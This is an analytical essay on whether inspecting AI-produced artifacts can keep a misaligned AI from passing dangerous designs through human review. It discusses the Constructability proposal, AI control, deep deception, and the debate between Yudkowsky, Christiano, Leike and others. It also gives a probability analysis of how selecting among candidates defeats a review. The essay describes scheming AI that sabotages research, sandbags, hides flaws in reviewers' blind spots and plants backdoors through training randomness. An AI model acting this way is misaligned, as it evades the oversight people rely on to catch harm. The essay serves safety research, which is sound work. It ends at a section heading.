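# Can a misaligned AI design things that pass human review and are still dangerous?

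## What is the proposal to inspect what an AI builds, and what could go wrong with it?

Safety by inspection means keeping dangerous things out of use by having people examine what an AI system makes, rather than by trusting the system. An AI system that nobody can vouch for produces something such as a computer program, a plan, a machine design, or a statistical model small enough to read. People then review it, and only what they approve is used. This is appealing partly because checking work is often easier than doing it. A written program also stays the same while people read it, whereas a powerful AI system operating in the world may act before they have finished examining it.

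The objection is that the AI system chooses which solution people see. Most jobs have many possible solutions, and a system capable enough to be worth using this way can presumably find several. If the system is *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues different aims from the people it works for, it could choose a solution that is dangerous in a way its reviewers do not check for.

### Constructability

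*Constructability*, published by Segerie and Gédéon in April 2024, is probably the clearest version of the proposal. Today's strongest AI systems are neural networks. Developers train them with a procedure that adjusts billions of numbers slightly after each wrong answer until the answers improve. Nobody writes the resulting rules or can simply read them. Segerie and Gédéon, then at the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, would keep such a network in a laboratory and "use it to produce safe artifacts". These artifacts would themselves be AI systems, but written in ordinary, readable code.

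The network would write this code one pull request at a time (a pull request is a proposed change to a program that others review before it goes in). Other language models would review each change, automatic tests would check each part in isolation, and a robot's software would run in simulation before it ran a robot. The code would leave the laboratory only after people had audited it and dangerous skills had been removed, and it would not learn anything further after that. Segerie and Gédéon say nobody can guarantee that a product of deep learning is safe, so they would contain the network writing the code with "AI control", a set of safeguards meant to hold even if the network is working against them.

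The two authors' best precedent for plain code being good enough is the chess program Stockfish, which used no deep learning before 2020. Between its first and tenth versions, its rating rose from 2748 to 3528, far beyond any human player, while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. But nobody had hand-coded a Go player as good as the neural network AlphaZero, and the authors leave open whether anyone could.

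The plan attracts people, such as Segerie, who doubt that anyone will make sense of neural networks after training. In *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* (2023), he argued that a list of everything a network represents would not reveal whether it is dangerous, because a component that responds to pictures of guns may belong to a dangerous system or to one that is good at spotting guns. The research has grown considerably since then, but the worry remains. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write that current methods explain only a fraction of what models do. They warn that a team could become falsely confident if it finds no mechanism for deception in the 30% of a network it has examined and the mechanism is in the other 70%. Even small networks have been hard to explain. Since 2023, researchers have published three explanations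 of how certain networks learned a piece of abstract algebra, and each new one showed the earlier ones to be incomplete. Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, goes further and calls after-the-fact explanation "structurally inadequate" for systems whose outputs become irreversible actions.

Much of this difficulty disappears for a system in use that is readable from the start, but it remains for the network that wrote the system.

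### The prototype and its successors

Segerie and Gédéon's prototype recognises one class of photographs, mostly of daisies. They trained four small networks to detect parts of the picture, one each for petals, the disk at the centre of the flower, leaves and stems, instead of a single network that classifies the picture directly. Each of the four has 960 parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. A fifth network, with 25 parameters, combines the petal and disk results to detect the flower head. A sixth, also with 25, combines the flower head, leaf and stem results into the final answer.

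The readable system, made of six small networks, was right 76% of the time on a test where guessing would score 50%. An ordinary network of about 1,000 parameters scored 92%. The post describes both systems as having fewer than 1,000 parameters, which is true of each small network, but the six together have 3,890. The readable system was therefore nearly four times as large as the ordinary one and made three times as many mistakes.

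The system could be separated into parts, as intended. Segerie and Gédéon could see the disk detector fail on a particular picture, and they could swap in a separately trained petal detector with no noticeable loss. But the parts were still small neural networks, and the researchers sorted the image fragments for training by hand because language models were too unreliable. They left the process in which an AI writes code and people audit it largely untested.

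The page for their funding request, Manifund's *Investigating constructability as a safer approach to machine-learning*, shows no money raised. One potential funder liked the direction but thought it would most likely fail. The page also reports that at one stage a component of the prototype had learned the wrong task and the layer above it had adapted. Gédéon concluded that the performance of the whole system does not reliably show whether each part is doing the task it is labeled with.

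Others have since tried the writing half of the idea with much better models. In *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models*, Poesia and Sampaio (2025) had a language model write small functions that measure features of an input, and fed the measurements to decision trees. The finished system contained no neural network and read handwritten digits with 96.9% accuracy, compared with 98.8% for the best network they tried and 95.6% for decision trees on the raw pixels. In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026) had a coding model write a classifier one rule at a time, and the results matched or beat specialised rule-learning methods.

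*Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (Mehta, Singh and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the full loop. In this project, an AI agent writes code that sets the numbers inside a network directly. Training is forbidden, and a separate agent audits every version for rule-breaking and unreadable edits. On 13 algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and multiplication, every run with the strongest model reached 100% accuracy. Results were weaker on the four language tasks, one of which failed outright. To test readability, the researchers had a model describe each finished network in at most 200 words, then gave only that description to a fresh session, which rebuilt networks that performed almost as well. Mehta and colleagues take this as support for trusting current models' explanations, but add that stronger agents will need continued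 vetting in case they embed "opaque heuristics".

In these experiments the auditor was often the same model as the writer, which is also common practice in industry. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey, sponsored by an AI code review vendor, of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. Of these, 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

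### The assumption about deep deception

Segerie and Gédéon explicitly adopt the working hypothesis that "deep deception" can be neglected. The term comes from the essay *Deep deceptiveness*, which describes a hypothetical case where developers train an AI system against every hint of deceit. The system still learns general skills for exploiting useful facts, and one such fact is that deceiving its developers would serve its objectives. These skills can then combine into deception even if none of them looks deceptive individually.

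They give three reasons for setting this concern aside: they think it is overestimated, most other plans make the same assumption, and the only remedy they know for a general superhuman system is formal proof inside an enormous simulation. These are reasons to get on with the work, but they are not evidence that the hypothesis is true. They also call their case for safety "a bit weaker" than their case for feasibility.

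The hypothesis also fits poorly with the rest of the plan. Boxing the coder makes sense only if it might be working against its overseers. Auditing its work part by part makes sense only if such a coder would leave evidence of this in at least one part. But a coder could work against its overseers without leaving that evidence in any single part.

### A contractor and an inspector

Suppose a contractor builds a house on a given plot for a given budget. The contractor is the *generator*, which in the cases that matter here is an AI system. The finished house is the *artifact*, the thing under review. A *candidate* is any house the contractor could have offered for that plot and budget, including those nobody will ever build.

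The inspector tests the wiring, measures the beams and runs the taps. All the houses that would pass these checks make up the *approved set*. If the inspector never opens a wall, missing fire barriers inside the walls are a *blind spot*, a kind of danger that this review does not detect however carefully the inspector carries it out. The approved set will contain some houses with that defect.

The *false acceptance rate* is the share of dangerous candidates that the review would accept. If 200 candidates are dangerous and 6 of them would pass, the rate is 3%. The rate describes the review routine but doesn't account for how the contractor chooses which house to offer. Choosing among candidates by some criterion is called *selection*, and much of the dispute about safety by inspection is about how selection affects a review when candidates are chosen by whether the review would approve them.

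### Where hidden flaws come from

If the fire barriers are missing, the inspector sees the same wall whatever the reason. A worker may have forgotten them. Or the firm may have spent years paying its crews a bonus for every house that passes. Crews who skimped inside the walls finished sooner and did better, so skimping became a habit without anyone deciding on it. Or the contractor may want the house to burn and, knowing the inspection routine, have left the barriers out on purpose.

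AI-written artifacts already contain many unintentional errors. Poesia and Sampaio built a classifier to tell land birds from water birds. It correctly classified every land bird shown against a land background, but only 84% of those shown against water. When they examined one mistake, they found that two of the three most influential features measured vegetation, as the features' written descriptions made clear. The classifier had come to rely on the background. Nothing hid this flaw from anyone who looked, so readability worked here as its advocates hope.

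The crews' bonus corresponds to training that rewards approval. Training that strengthens whatever earns a good rating strengthens real quality, but also any fault that makes the task easier and that raters miss. This can happen without the AI planning to deceive anyone. A milder version appeared in work by Mehta and colleagues, where an agent was building a model to predict brain activity in people listening to stories. Its score (a correlation with the measured activity) jumped in one step from 0.067 to 0.104. The new features recorded only how far into the story the words came, not what they meant, and this position happened to track a quirk at the start and end of each brain scan. The researchers caught the flaw by reading the model. The reward was for prediction, so nothing in the process favoured hiding the flaw. If the reward had been a reader's approval, the version with the visible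 flaw would have lost out, and a version that the reader did not understand might have survived. Segerie's essay quotes an old warning that optimising against what an interpreter can see also optimises against being interpretable.

The objection to safety by inspection is that a misaligned AI could deliberately design something harmful that passes review. This is hard to study directly, because an experimenter would need to know what the system is aiming at. Much of the available evidence therefore comes from approval training, in which a system learns to produce work that reviewers approve. Researchers can set up and measure this training, and it tends to leave flaws in reviewers' blind spots, where a deliberate designer would also hide them. Researchers can also use *planted flaws*, which an experimenter (or a saboteur) puts into an artifact on purpose, to find out how much reviewers miss.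 Neither kind of evidence fully captures a deliberate designer's ability to choose the harm as well as where to hide it.

A reader of *Constructability* pointed out that clever programmers can often hide malicious behaviour in code that seems to contain, at worst, innocent mistakes. A reviewer would therefore have to guard against every bug to guard fully against malice. As a remedy, the reader suggested limiting the kind of code the generator may submit.

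### Why reading is not foreseeing

One reason code can be dangerous even when every line is clear is that a program's effects depend on things outside its text. Segerie's essay gives the example of a system that consults a recipe book and does what the book says. A reader can fully understand that instruction without knowing what the system will cook. The essay also quotes the more general point that an AI system's outputs pass through the real world, which people know only in part, before they have their consequences.

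The same thing happens in ordinary software. Woodruff (2026), in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It*, recounts Microsoft's report on its outage of November 2026. In July the company had shipped a fix to the servers in front of its office software. The fix contained a bug that made the servers lock up, but only under a particular kind of load, and it ran worldwide for more than three months. Reviewers could read the code throughout that time, but the load that triggered the bug was not in the code. Microsoft said that AI agents had nothing to do with the outage.

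Mehta and colleagues' network for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers is a clearer example. It replaces the two numbers with the smaller one and their difference, and repeats this 1,000 times. The rule is correct and easy to follow. A thousand repetitions are exactly enough for 999 and 1, the slowest pair of numbers below 1,000, and the test included no larger numbers. Given 5,000 and 1, the network would stop about 4,000 subtractions too early.

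Longer code makes this problem worse. One of Poesia and Sampaio's chess models can draw on up to 50,000 lines of AI-written code, split into hundreds of short functions with plain descriptions. A patient reader could understand any one function in a few minutes, but it is harder to predict how the functions will act together on a position nobody has tried. Reviewers would have to look for deep deception, if it exists, in those combinations.

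## Why might a search for approval defeat inspection, and is the argument sound?

The idea of using a powerful AI safely by reading its suggestions before acting on them is more than a decade older than *Constructability*. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a group that warned about powerful AI and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). One of his objections was that the group seemed to neglect the difference between a tool and an agent.

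### The exchange over "tool AI"

*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints a passage in which Karnofsky uses Google Maps as an example of a *tool* AI. It plans routes far better than he can, but it has no "utility" to maximise. It displays a route, which the user can follow or ignore. In Karnofsky's terms, an *agent* AI would find the action that scores highest on some measure and carry it out, whereas a tool AI would only describe that action, its likely effects and the alternatives. He sketched a program for a tool AI that would go through every possible action, predict the outcome, score it by what the user asked for, and report the highest-scoring action.

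Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that four parts of this program were "magical", meaning that nobody had said how they would work: understanding what the user wants, predicting the world, searching for plans, and explaining the result. No program can search every action. Even for the Rubik's Cube, researchers needed 15 years to prove that some position requires at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves any position within 20. A planner that beat humanity at harder problems would have to invent new methods. Its answer would then depend on both the question and which answers those methods could easily reach.

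Getting the planner to explain its answer is no easier. A chess computer's full reason for recommending a pawn move is a tree of billions of positions. A planner might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that will cure cancer, when nobody can confirm even that the protein will fold as predicted. Requiring plans that people can understand means that someone has to define a good explanation. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The planner replies that death is certain and close, and the patient commits suicide, which ends the disease at no cost. This can happen if the planner is scored on whether its predictions come true. If it is scored on the outcome instead, it may say something false that leads people to the outcome it counts as good. Yudkowsky did not claim that any one of these failures was certain, and he admitted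 that he had made little progress on stating precisely what people gain by approving an AI's suggestions.

In *Tools versus agents* (2012), Stuart Armstrong focused on how an AI explains its plans. He imagined people asking a superintelligent tool, with no aims beyond answering the question, how to prevent human suffering. People could easily choose between plans labelled "kill everyone" and "cure every disease", but Armstrong pointed out that a real plan would be a long list of steps, such as running a certain algorithm, funding a certain laboratory and emailing a certain politician. People could judge it only by the tool's summary, so nearly all of the problem lies in that summary.

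Suppose the designers tell the tool to prefer plans whose summaries people will later agree were good. A plan to kill everyone could come top with the summary "cure all humans". So could a plan in which the tool takes over the world and rewires people's minds until they agree. Armstrong concluded that any ranking based on people's reaction to a summary has this weakness. People could not repair it by comparing sample summaries either, because they would not know what the samples were summaries of. He thought the best they could do was spot checks, which he considered weak protection for plans that would shape the whole future. (He also noticed that people can stop a plan midway, which limits what is worth proposing.)

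Some of Armstrong's readers objected that he had changed the tool. A program that ranks bridge designs by strength alone gains nothing by describing a design misleadingly. The problem starts when the score also depends on how people react to the list. One reader added that scoring reactions can also help, because a planner that needs consent won't openly propose killing everyone.

I think Karnofsky's critics were right about a kind of tool that he hadn't quite proposed but that developers later built.

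OpenAI used about 50,000 human comparisons to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to give the answers that people preferred. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at the company, describes this as very good news in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), because so little feedback changed the model's behaviour so much. In the same essay he writes that "at some point our models will learn to fool our human evaluators".

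### Four items in *AGI Ruin*

Yudkowsky stated the objection in its most general form in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a numbered list of reasons to expect powerful AI to kill everyone. Items 27 to 30 concern inspection.

Segerie's essay quoted two of these points: training an AI against a detector of bad intentions partly produces intentions that are harder to detect (item 27), and an AI's outputs affect a world people only partly know (item 29). Another is that an AI smarter than its reviewers considers options they never think of, so they cannot check everything it checked (item 28).

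In item 30, Yudkowsky applies these limits to what he calls a *pivotal act*, a single act large enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. People cannot perform such an act today, so an AI that could would be using facts they don't have, and they could not work out the results of its plan from their own knowledge. Yudkowsky concludes that no output can be both powerful enough to save the world and simple enough for people to check first. Later in the list, he compares this to showing people in the thirteenth century the correct design of an air conditioner. They would not understand from the design why the air comes out cold, because it uses laws of physics they have never heard of.

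Only the item about detectors concerns selection. The other three concern the limits of human understanding and would apply equally to an AI with no wish to deceive anyone. The air conditioner shows that people can check some things they don't understand, since anyone in the thirteenth century could have felt the cold air. Slow or distant harms are harder to check this way. Twentieth-century engineers understood air conditioners well but still filled many of them with refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, and nobody suspected the damage for decades.

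Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on people's preferences, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that Yudkowsky's claim about checking was "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He wrote that verifying a solution is much easier than generating one in virtually every field of research and development. He also disagreed that everything depends on one enormous act, arguing that AI systems could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as advancing safety research or demonstrating the risk convincingly. People would then not have to judge a plan for the whole world at once.

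But Christiano agrees with more of the argument than this suggests. He thinks there is probably no training reward that he would be happy for an arbitrarily smart AI to maximise as hard as possible. He hopes instead for a reward that improves in step with the AI. So both men expect a fixed review to fail if an AI optimises hard enough to pass it, but they disagree about whether reviewers can keep improving fast enough.

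### The argument in steps

The objection to safety by inspection rests on five premises:

1. The job has many possible solutions, and the review would accept some that are dangerous.
2. The generator can predict fairly well what the review will accept.
3. The generator chooses by approval, either because training rewarded approval or because it needs approval to pursue aims of its own.
4. The generator can reach a dangerous candidate that passes as easily as a safe one, or wants the dangerous one enough to keep looking.
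5. Reviewers cannot make up the difference before use by taking longer, getting help or running tests.

If all five are true, approval is poor evidence of safety.

Few people in this debate deny that reviews miss things, or that a capable AI could learn what its reviewers like. Whether the AI chooses designs for their likelihood of approval depends on how people train and use it. The argument's soundness therefore depends mostly on the last two premises, which concern how easy it is to find a dangerous design that passes review and whether better reviewing makes this harder.

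What the fourth premise requires depends on the AI's motives. An AI that only wants approval will produce whatever passes most easily, whether that is good work or something dangerous. A misaligned AI may search much longer, because it wants what the dangerous design would do. For such an AI, it hardly matters how common dangerous designs are among those that pass, as long as it can find one.

### Counting the proposals that look promising

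In *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), Leike proposed building an AI to do alignment research, which aims to get AI systems to pursue what people intend, while people concentrate on judging its work. In the discussion that followed, one critic objected that rewarding research for looking promising to a reviewer also rewards research that fools the reviewer. Another commenter tried to quantify the problem.

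The commenter treated a proposal as a string of 10,000 bits. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ such strings. Perhaps 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them are coherent English, 2²⁰⁰ are alignment proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, and 2¹⁰⁰ of those are correct. One bit of selection halves the number of possibilities, so narrowing all the strings to the promising proposals takes 9,800 bits, and narrowing them to the correct ones takes 9,900. An AI that selects only for looking promising stops 100 bits short. If it picked at random from the promising proposals, about one pick in 10³⁰ would be correct.

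Selecting more strongly for proposals that look promising does not supply the missing 100 bits, because all 2²⁰⁰ already look promising. The commenter thought the bits could plausibly come from elsewhere, such as the process used to do the research. People who do research truthfully reach only a tiny fraction of the 2²⁰⁰ persuasive ideas, and most of what they reach is correct. An AI that followed the same process would be aligned enough for the job.

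Someone asked whether all those persuasive proposals would survive a week of study by a researcher as good as Christiano. The reply was that longer study probably shrinks the number, with a guess for each length of time. If the number of correct proposals stays at 2¹⁰⁰, the guesses work out like this:

| Time spent reviewing | Proposals that still persuade | Bits still missing | Chance that a random one is correct |
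|---|---|---|---|
| A quick rating during training | 2³⁰⁰ | 200 | 1 in 10⁶⁰ |
| A day | 2²⁵⁰ | 150 | 1 in 10⁴⁵ |
| A month | 2²⁰⁰ | 100 | 1 in 10³⁰ |
| Five years | 2¹⁵⁰ | 50 | 1 in 10¹⁵ |

These figures are hypothetical, but they show that a review can improve greatly and still pass mostly bad proposals if enough of them were bad to begin with. Another commenter made the same point without figures, using the set of all possible ten-page documents. The commenter argued that only a tiny fraction of the documents that look good are good, because being good is a complicated extra requirement, and each such requirement rules out almost everything left in a very large set.

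### Does the count apply to human authors?

A defender of Leike's plan answered that this reasoning applies equally to people. If it were sound, almost everything a human wrote in order to look like good alignment work would be persuasive and wrong, which the defender thought was "kind of true and kind of not true". The count is the same no matter how intelligent the writer is, and the reviewer's skill doesn't change it until that skill is close to perfect. The defender took this as a sign that the count leaves out what matters. It would be more informative to ask what sociopathic humans would get away with if they were given the work.

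This is a good reply if the count is meant as a forecast. No author picks at random from everything that would persuade. If some way of doing research produces nine sound proposals for every persuasive but unsound one, then 90% of what passes is sound, however many unsound proposals could exist. The forecast should depend on how often a particular generator produces each kind, and the number of possible documents is very little evidence of that.

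The reply is less successful as a defence of inspection, because it relies on how human authors work. Their proposals contain honest mistakes, as another participant noted, but people are unlikely to have chosen those proposals for looking secure while being insecure. Reviewers have been relying on the author's good faith, whether or not they could have told a safe proposal from an unsafe one. Human authors can also show others how they reached their conclusions, and people find it harder to fake a whole line of thought than a finished result. An AI may think so differently from people that it would find it easier to invent a readable line of thought than to actually follow one.

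One participant in the discussion suggested training the AI to imitate existing alignment research instead of rewarding it for pleasing reviewers. The aim is to copy the 100 missing bits from human researchers. This removes the pressure to look good, but the participant acknowledged that the AI might still have acquired aims of its own.

The defender's other reply was that the length of the evaluation matters. In a short evaluation, fooling the reviewer is easier than doing good work. In a long one, where equally well-informed critics look for flaws, the defender expected good work to become the easier option quite quickly, though this would depend on the kind of work. A sound proposal can be defended by telling the truth, but a deceptive one has to survive every question the critics think of. The guesses in the table suggest the opposite, but they only estimate how many bad proposals survive,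 not how hard those proposals are to find.

### Is checking easier than designing?

Leike makes the fullest case that checking work is easier than producing it. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that many problems are far harder to solve than their solutions are to check. Football crowds can tell who is winning without being able to play. Employers spend much less time judging staff than the staff spend working, and shoppers can compare smartphones they couldn't build.

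His most detailed example is NeurIPS, a large AI conference. Writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours, and reviewing one takes about 12 (four reviewers at three hours each). When two committees judged the same papers, they agreed on whether to accept them 77% of the time. They would often agree even by chance, because the conference accepts roughly a quarter of its papers, and two committees that each accepted a quarter at random would agree 62.5% of the time. More importantly for inspection, agreement does not show that the verdict was right, since two committees with the same blind spot will agree about a paper that exploits it.

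Leike gives exceptions to his claim that evaluating work is easier than producing it. Writing your own signature is easier than judging whether a signature is genuine, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than recognizing that the encrypted file shows a dog. He also warns that work made to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary work. A malicious AI could plant a hidden weakness in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it. If reviewers cannot run a program until they have approved it, Leike thinks rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding a hidden flaw, which would weaken the case for having people audit an untrusted AI's code.

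His partial answer is to be strict. In the discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, he wrote that accepting a bad proposal is much worse than rejecting a good one, because the AI can always produce more. A review that rejects 99 of every 100 correct proposals loses less than 7 bits, and gains overall if the same strictness removes a larger share of the bad ones. Under this policy, reviewers would reject a program that relies on the AI's unexplained hunch that some number is prime, whether or not the hunch is honest. This policy wastes work and loses some inventions. More drafts also mean more chances for a bad one to get through, and strictness helps only with doubts that occur to the reviewer. Leike himself thought people were unlikely to be able to reject every bad proposal, and had more faith in people with AI assistants that point out flaws.

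John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, disagrees with Christiano about everyday products as well as about AI. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he considers his keyboard, water bottle, carpet and refrigerator. If he researched any of them thoroughly, he writes, he would usually find a flaw he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to have fixed. Manufacturers have no reason to spend money fixing flaws that buyers don't notice. Buyers miss them because they don't know what to look at, and Wentworth expects people who hand over alignment work to AI to have the same difficulty.

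Wentworth and Leike draw opposite lessons from shopping, but both describe products as good in the respects that buyers can judge. Wentworth thinks those respects are few, while Leike thinks they are usually enough. Leike's own counterexample is food supplements, which often lack the advertised ingredients because buyers would need a laboratory to check.

Readers of Wentworth's post replied that almost anything looks improvable after enough research, and that someone with little time still does far better buying a refrigerator than building one. Both points seem right. Wentworth's refrigerator is worse than it could be, but it keeps food cold and doesn't start fires. His examples are good evidence that approved things have flaws their buyers never see, but weaker evidence that those flaws are disastrous, since a manufacturer who skimps gains nothing from a fire and may well be sued for one.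 Wentworth thinks there is a significant chance that AI will successfully do most alignment work, even though he sees almost no chance that Christiano is right about how easy checking is.

Cryptography is perhaps a better comparison, because its designers expect attackers. A sceptic in the discussion of Leike's plan cited it, along with philosophy, to show how easily informal arguments with hidden flaws convince people. The sceptic asked how reviewers would know when to stop and switch the system on, even if they learned to distrust such arguments and keep looking for flaws. The defender replied that recognising a good encryption method is easier than inventing one, and recognising an attack is easier than thinking of it. Many of the historical failures also had fairly obvious gaps, which would have prompted a search for something better if AI labour had made searching easy.

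The sceptic answered with the example of AES, a widely used encryption method. Designing it took perhaps a tenth of the effort that people had spent learning what makes an encryption method good, including discovering the attacks it must withstand. Even now nobody can prove that AES is secure. If someone learned how to recognise a secure method with certainty, finding one might be trivial by comparison. The defender is right that an attack is easy to recognise once found. But a long search that finds no attack does not prove that none exists, so it remains unclear when to stop searching.

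A reviewer facing a misaligned generator has to find a flaw that the generator has tried to hide, so the relevant comparison is between hiding a flaw and finding it. Much of this dispute instead compares designing with checking, as when people point out that a smartphone is easier to check than to design. Christiano's examples from research mostly involve researchers who were trying to get things right, so they are weak evidence about how hard it is to find deliberately hidden flaws.

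### Experiments, proofs and arguments

In a 2025 essay, the fifth in his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether AI could safely do alignment research at the level of the best human experts. He separates two ways of judging work. Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can examine the book, or can ask who wrote it and how. Most real judgements mix the two. People usually have good reason to believe that a colleague is trying to do good research. They have much less evidence that an AI is, so they have to examine its work more thoroughly, even if the work is otherwise identical.

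How well people can judge work depends on the field. In what Carlsmith calls "number go up" work, they can use a single measurement, such as how accurately a model predicts text from the internet. In ordinary science, they argue about whether an experiment was well designed and what its result means, but they can make predictions and run another experiment, and in some fields they can check the mathematics. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly strong record here. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people have to rely on thought and argument, without a result to show who was right. He considers the human record in these fields weak because disagreements are widespread and rarely end.

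Much alignment research consists of experiments on AI systems, and Carlsmith is reasonably optimistic about judging those experiments. He worries more about judging overall strategies, descriptions of new dangers, and arguments that a system is safe enough to use. His plan is to automate the experimental work first. The large amount of research this produces could then test methods for judging the rest, including AI assistants that help reviewers and tools for looking inside the AI that did the work.

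Carlsmith acknowledges that assistance has limits. A huge team of average crowd workers would probably fail to judge new work in string theory, even with the task divided into small pieces and AI systems debating each point. Expert physicists might likewise fail to judge superhuman string theory. But Carlsmith is asking only about AI at the level of top human experts, which is a much easier case than Yudkowsky's.

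Carlsmith calls research conceptual when nobody can test it before they have to judge it. Einstein's theory of relativity was highly abstract, but it doesn't count because it made predictions that people could check. Whether a program counts depends on how well reviewers can test it first. If they can run it in a realistic simulation, they can judge it much as scientists judge an experiment, at least for the conditions they simulate. But they have to read the code and argue about what it will do if they must not run it until they trust it, or if the danger appears only in conditions they can't reproduce. A plan to reorganise an economy is almost entirely conceptual, because the only full test is to carry it out.

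Carlsmith's optimism about experimental work also depends partly on the AI not *scheming*, which means secretly working to gain power. A scheming AI could sabotage its research, hold back its best work, and behave well whenever people study it. Evidence about the AI then becomes unreliable when it is most needed, so people have to rely more on examining its work. Carlsmith says the idea of using such an AI "should scare us", and he would consider it only for work that people can check very robustly, with other safeguards in place, and only until they have found a way to rule out scheming.

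### Which versions survive

Yudkowsky's claim that people can't check anything powerful enough to matter is too strong. A computer can verify a long mathematical proof line by line, whether or not its author was honest. Leike cites an AI that proves theorems as a fairly safe system that would clearly help alignment research. But someone still has to choose what to prove and argue informally that the theorem captures what people care about. Yudkowsky's claim holds better for a single, irreversible plan that relies on facts its reviewers don't know.

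The count of promising proposals shows that approval alone isn't enough to establish that a proposal is safe. Reviewers approve both safe and dangerous candidates, so telling them apart requires something besides that review, such as an honest author, a different test or a proof. The count doesn't show that most approved work will be bad, because it leaves out how the generator searches.

If the generator is optimized only for approval, the argument is strongest for quick reviews and for work that people can judge only by arguing about it. The argument weakens as tests improve, because doing the job properly eventually becomes the easiest way to pass.

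The argument is hardest to dismiss when the generator is misaligned. Smartphones, conference papers and employees come from people who mostly had nothing to gain from a disaster, so their record offers little reassurance here. Longer reviews and better tests still help, because fewer dangerous designs pass them and those that do are harder to find. But a misaligned generator needs only one such design, and whether it finds one depends on how rare they are and how hard it can search.

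## How much can selection weaken a good review?

Suppose a review accepts 90% of safe designs and 1% of dangerous ones, and 1% of the designs people submit are dangerous by accident. Out of 10,000 submissions, 9,900 are safe and 100 are dangerous. The review accepts 8,910 of the safe designs and one of the dangerous ones, so about 1 approved design in 8,900 is dangerous. This follows from Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on new evidence. Safe designs are 90 times as likely to pass, so the review raises the ratio of safe to dangerous designs from 99 to 1 to 8,910 to 1.

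Now suppose a misaligned generator has *n* dangerous candidates for the same job and knows which of them the review would accept. If each candidate independently has a 99% chance of failing review, at least one passes with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 10% for 10 candidates, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500, even though the reviewers are as careful as before. If the generator had to submit one of its 100 candidates at random, it would still succeed only 1% of the time.

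Suppose the 100 dangerous submissions in every 10,000 were each chosen from 500 candidates. About 99 of them now pass, along with the same 8,910 safe designs, so 1 approved design in 91 is dangerous. That is 1.1%, slightly more than the 1% that would result from approving every submission, because reviewers reject a tenth of the safe designs and almost none of the dangerous ones.

### Why a measured error rate doesn't carry over

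A review's error rate depends on the designs used to test it. If the 1% rate was measured on ordinary dangerous designs, it indicates how the review will do on similar designs. It may not apply to a generator that submits only the designs it predicts will pass, because those are a different group.

Measuring the miss rate more carefully requires many more test designs. To hold the risk at 1% against 100 candidates, a review could miss only about 1 dangerous design in 10,000. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) discusses the same difficulty in software testing, where a failure that affects one input in 10,000 may take many thousands of runs to observe even once. To be 95% confident that a review's miss rate was below 1 in 10,000, testers would have to present about 30,000 dangerous designs and see every one rejected. Even then, the result would cover only the kinds of designs the testers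 had thought to include.

Developers of language models face a similar problem even when no opponent is searching for failures. If one question in a million makes a model misbehave, the model will probably misbehave at least once in a million questions, but a small test will almost certainly miss the problem. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) therefore uses the worst results in a small test to predict the worst results at scale. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) calculates the chance of at least one very risky question among *n* with the formula used above for *n* candidates. Both forecasts depend on future questions resembling the test questions, and a generator that selects its submissions violates that assumption.

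### What the 63% depends on

The formula assumes that each of the 100 candidates passes or fails independently. In practice, the chance that at least one passes depends on how many different dangerous ideas they contain. If they are all small variations on one idea, they will probably pass or fail together, and the generator has little more than a single 1% chance. If they fall into ten families of ten, and all members of a family pass or fail together, the chance is about 10%.

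Independence can also fail in the generator's favour. The 1% might come entirely from one kind of danger that the review never detects, while it catches every other kind. A generator that knew this and could build that kind of danger would need only one candidate. A generator that couldn't build it would fail however many candidates it made. The 63% applies to a generator that knows how the review will judge each finished candidate but doesn't know in advance which kinds of danger the review misses.

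Foresight accounts for the whole difference between 1% and 63%, and a generator with imperfect foresight would have a chance somewhere in between. Repeated attempts can replace foresight if reviewers allow them. A generator that submits its 100 candidates blindly, one after another, also has a 63% chance that at least one passes. Unlike a generator with foresight, though, it would typically have dozens of dangerous designs rejected first, which ought to make reviewers suspicious.

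The formula also takes the number of dangerous candidates as given. With only five, the chance that at least one passes review is under 5%. A generator that produced dangerous designs only as often as honest designers do, 1 time in 100, would have to produce about 10,000 designs to get 100 dangerous ones. A generator that deliberately makes dangerous designs would need far fewer in total.

Finally, the generator has to be selecting for dangerous designs. Suppose it selects only for approval, drawing candidates from the ordinary mix and submitting the first that would pass. Almost everything that passes is safe, so its submission is dangerous only 1 time in 8,900, however many candidates it looks through. The risk is much higher when the job is so hard that safe solutions are rare. If only 1 candidate in 10,000 is safe, the same review passes 111 dangerous candidates for every safe one, and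 even a generator that selects only for approval will nearly always submit a dangerous design.

### Adding reviewers

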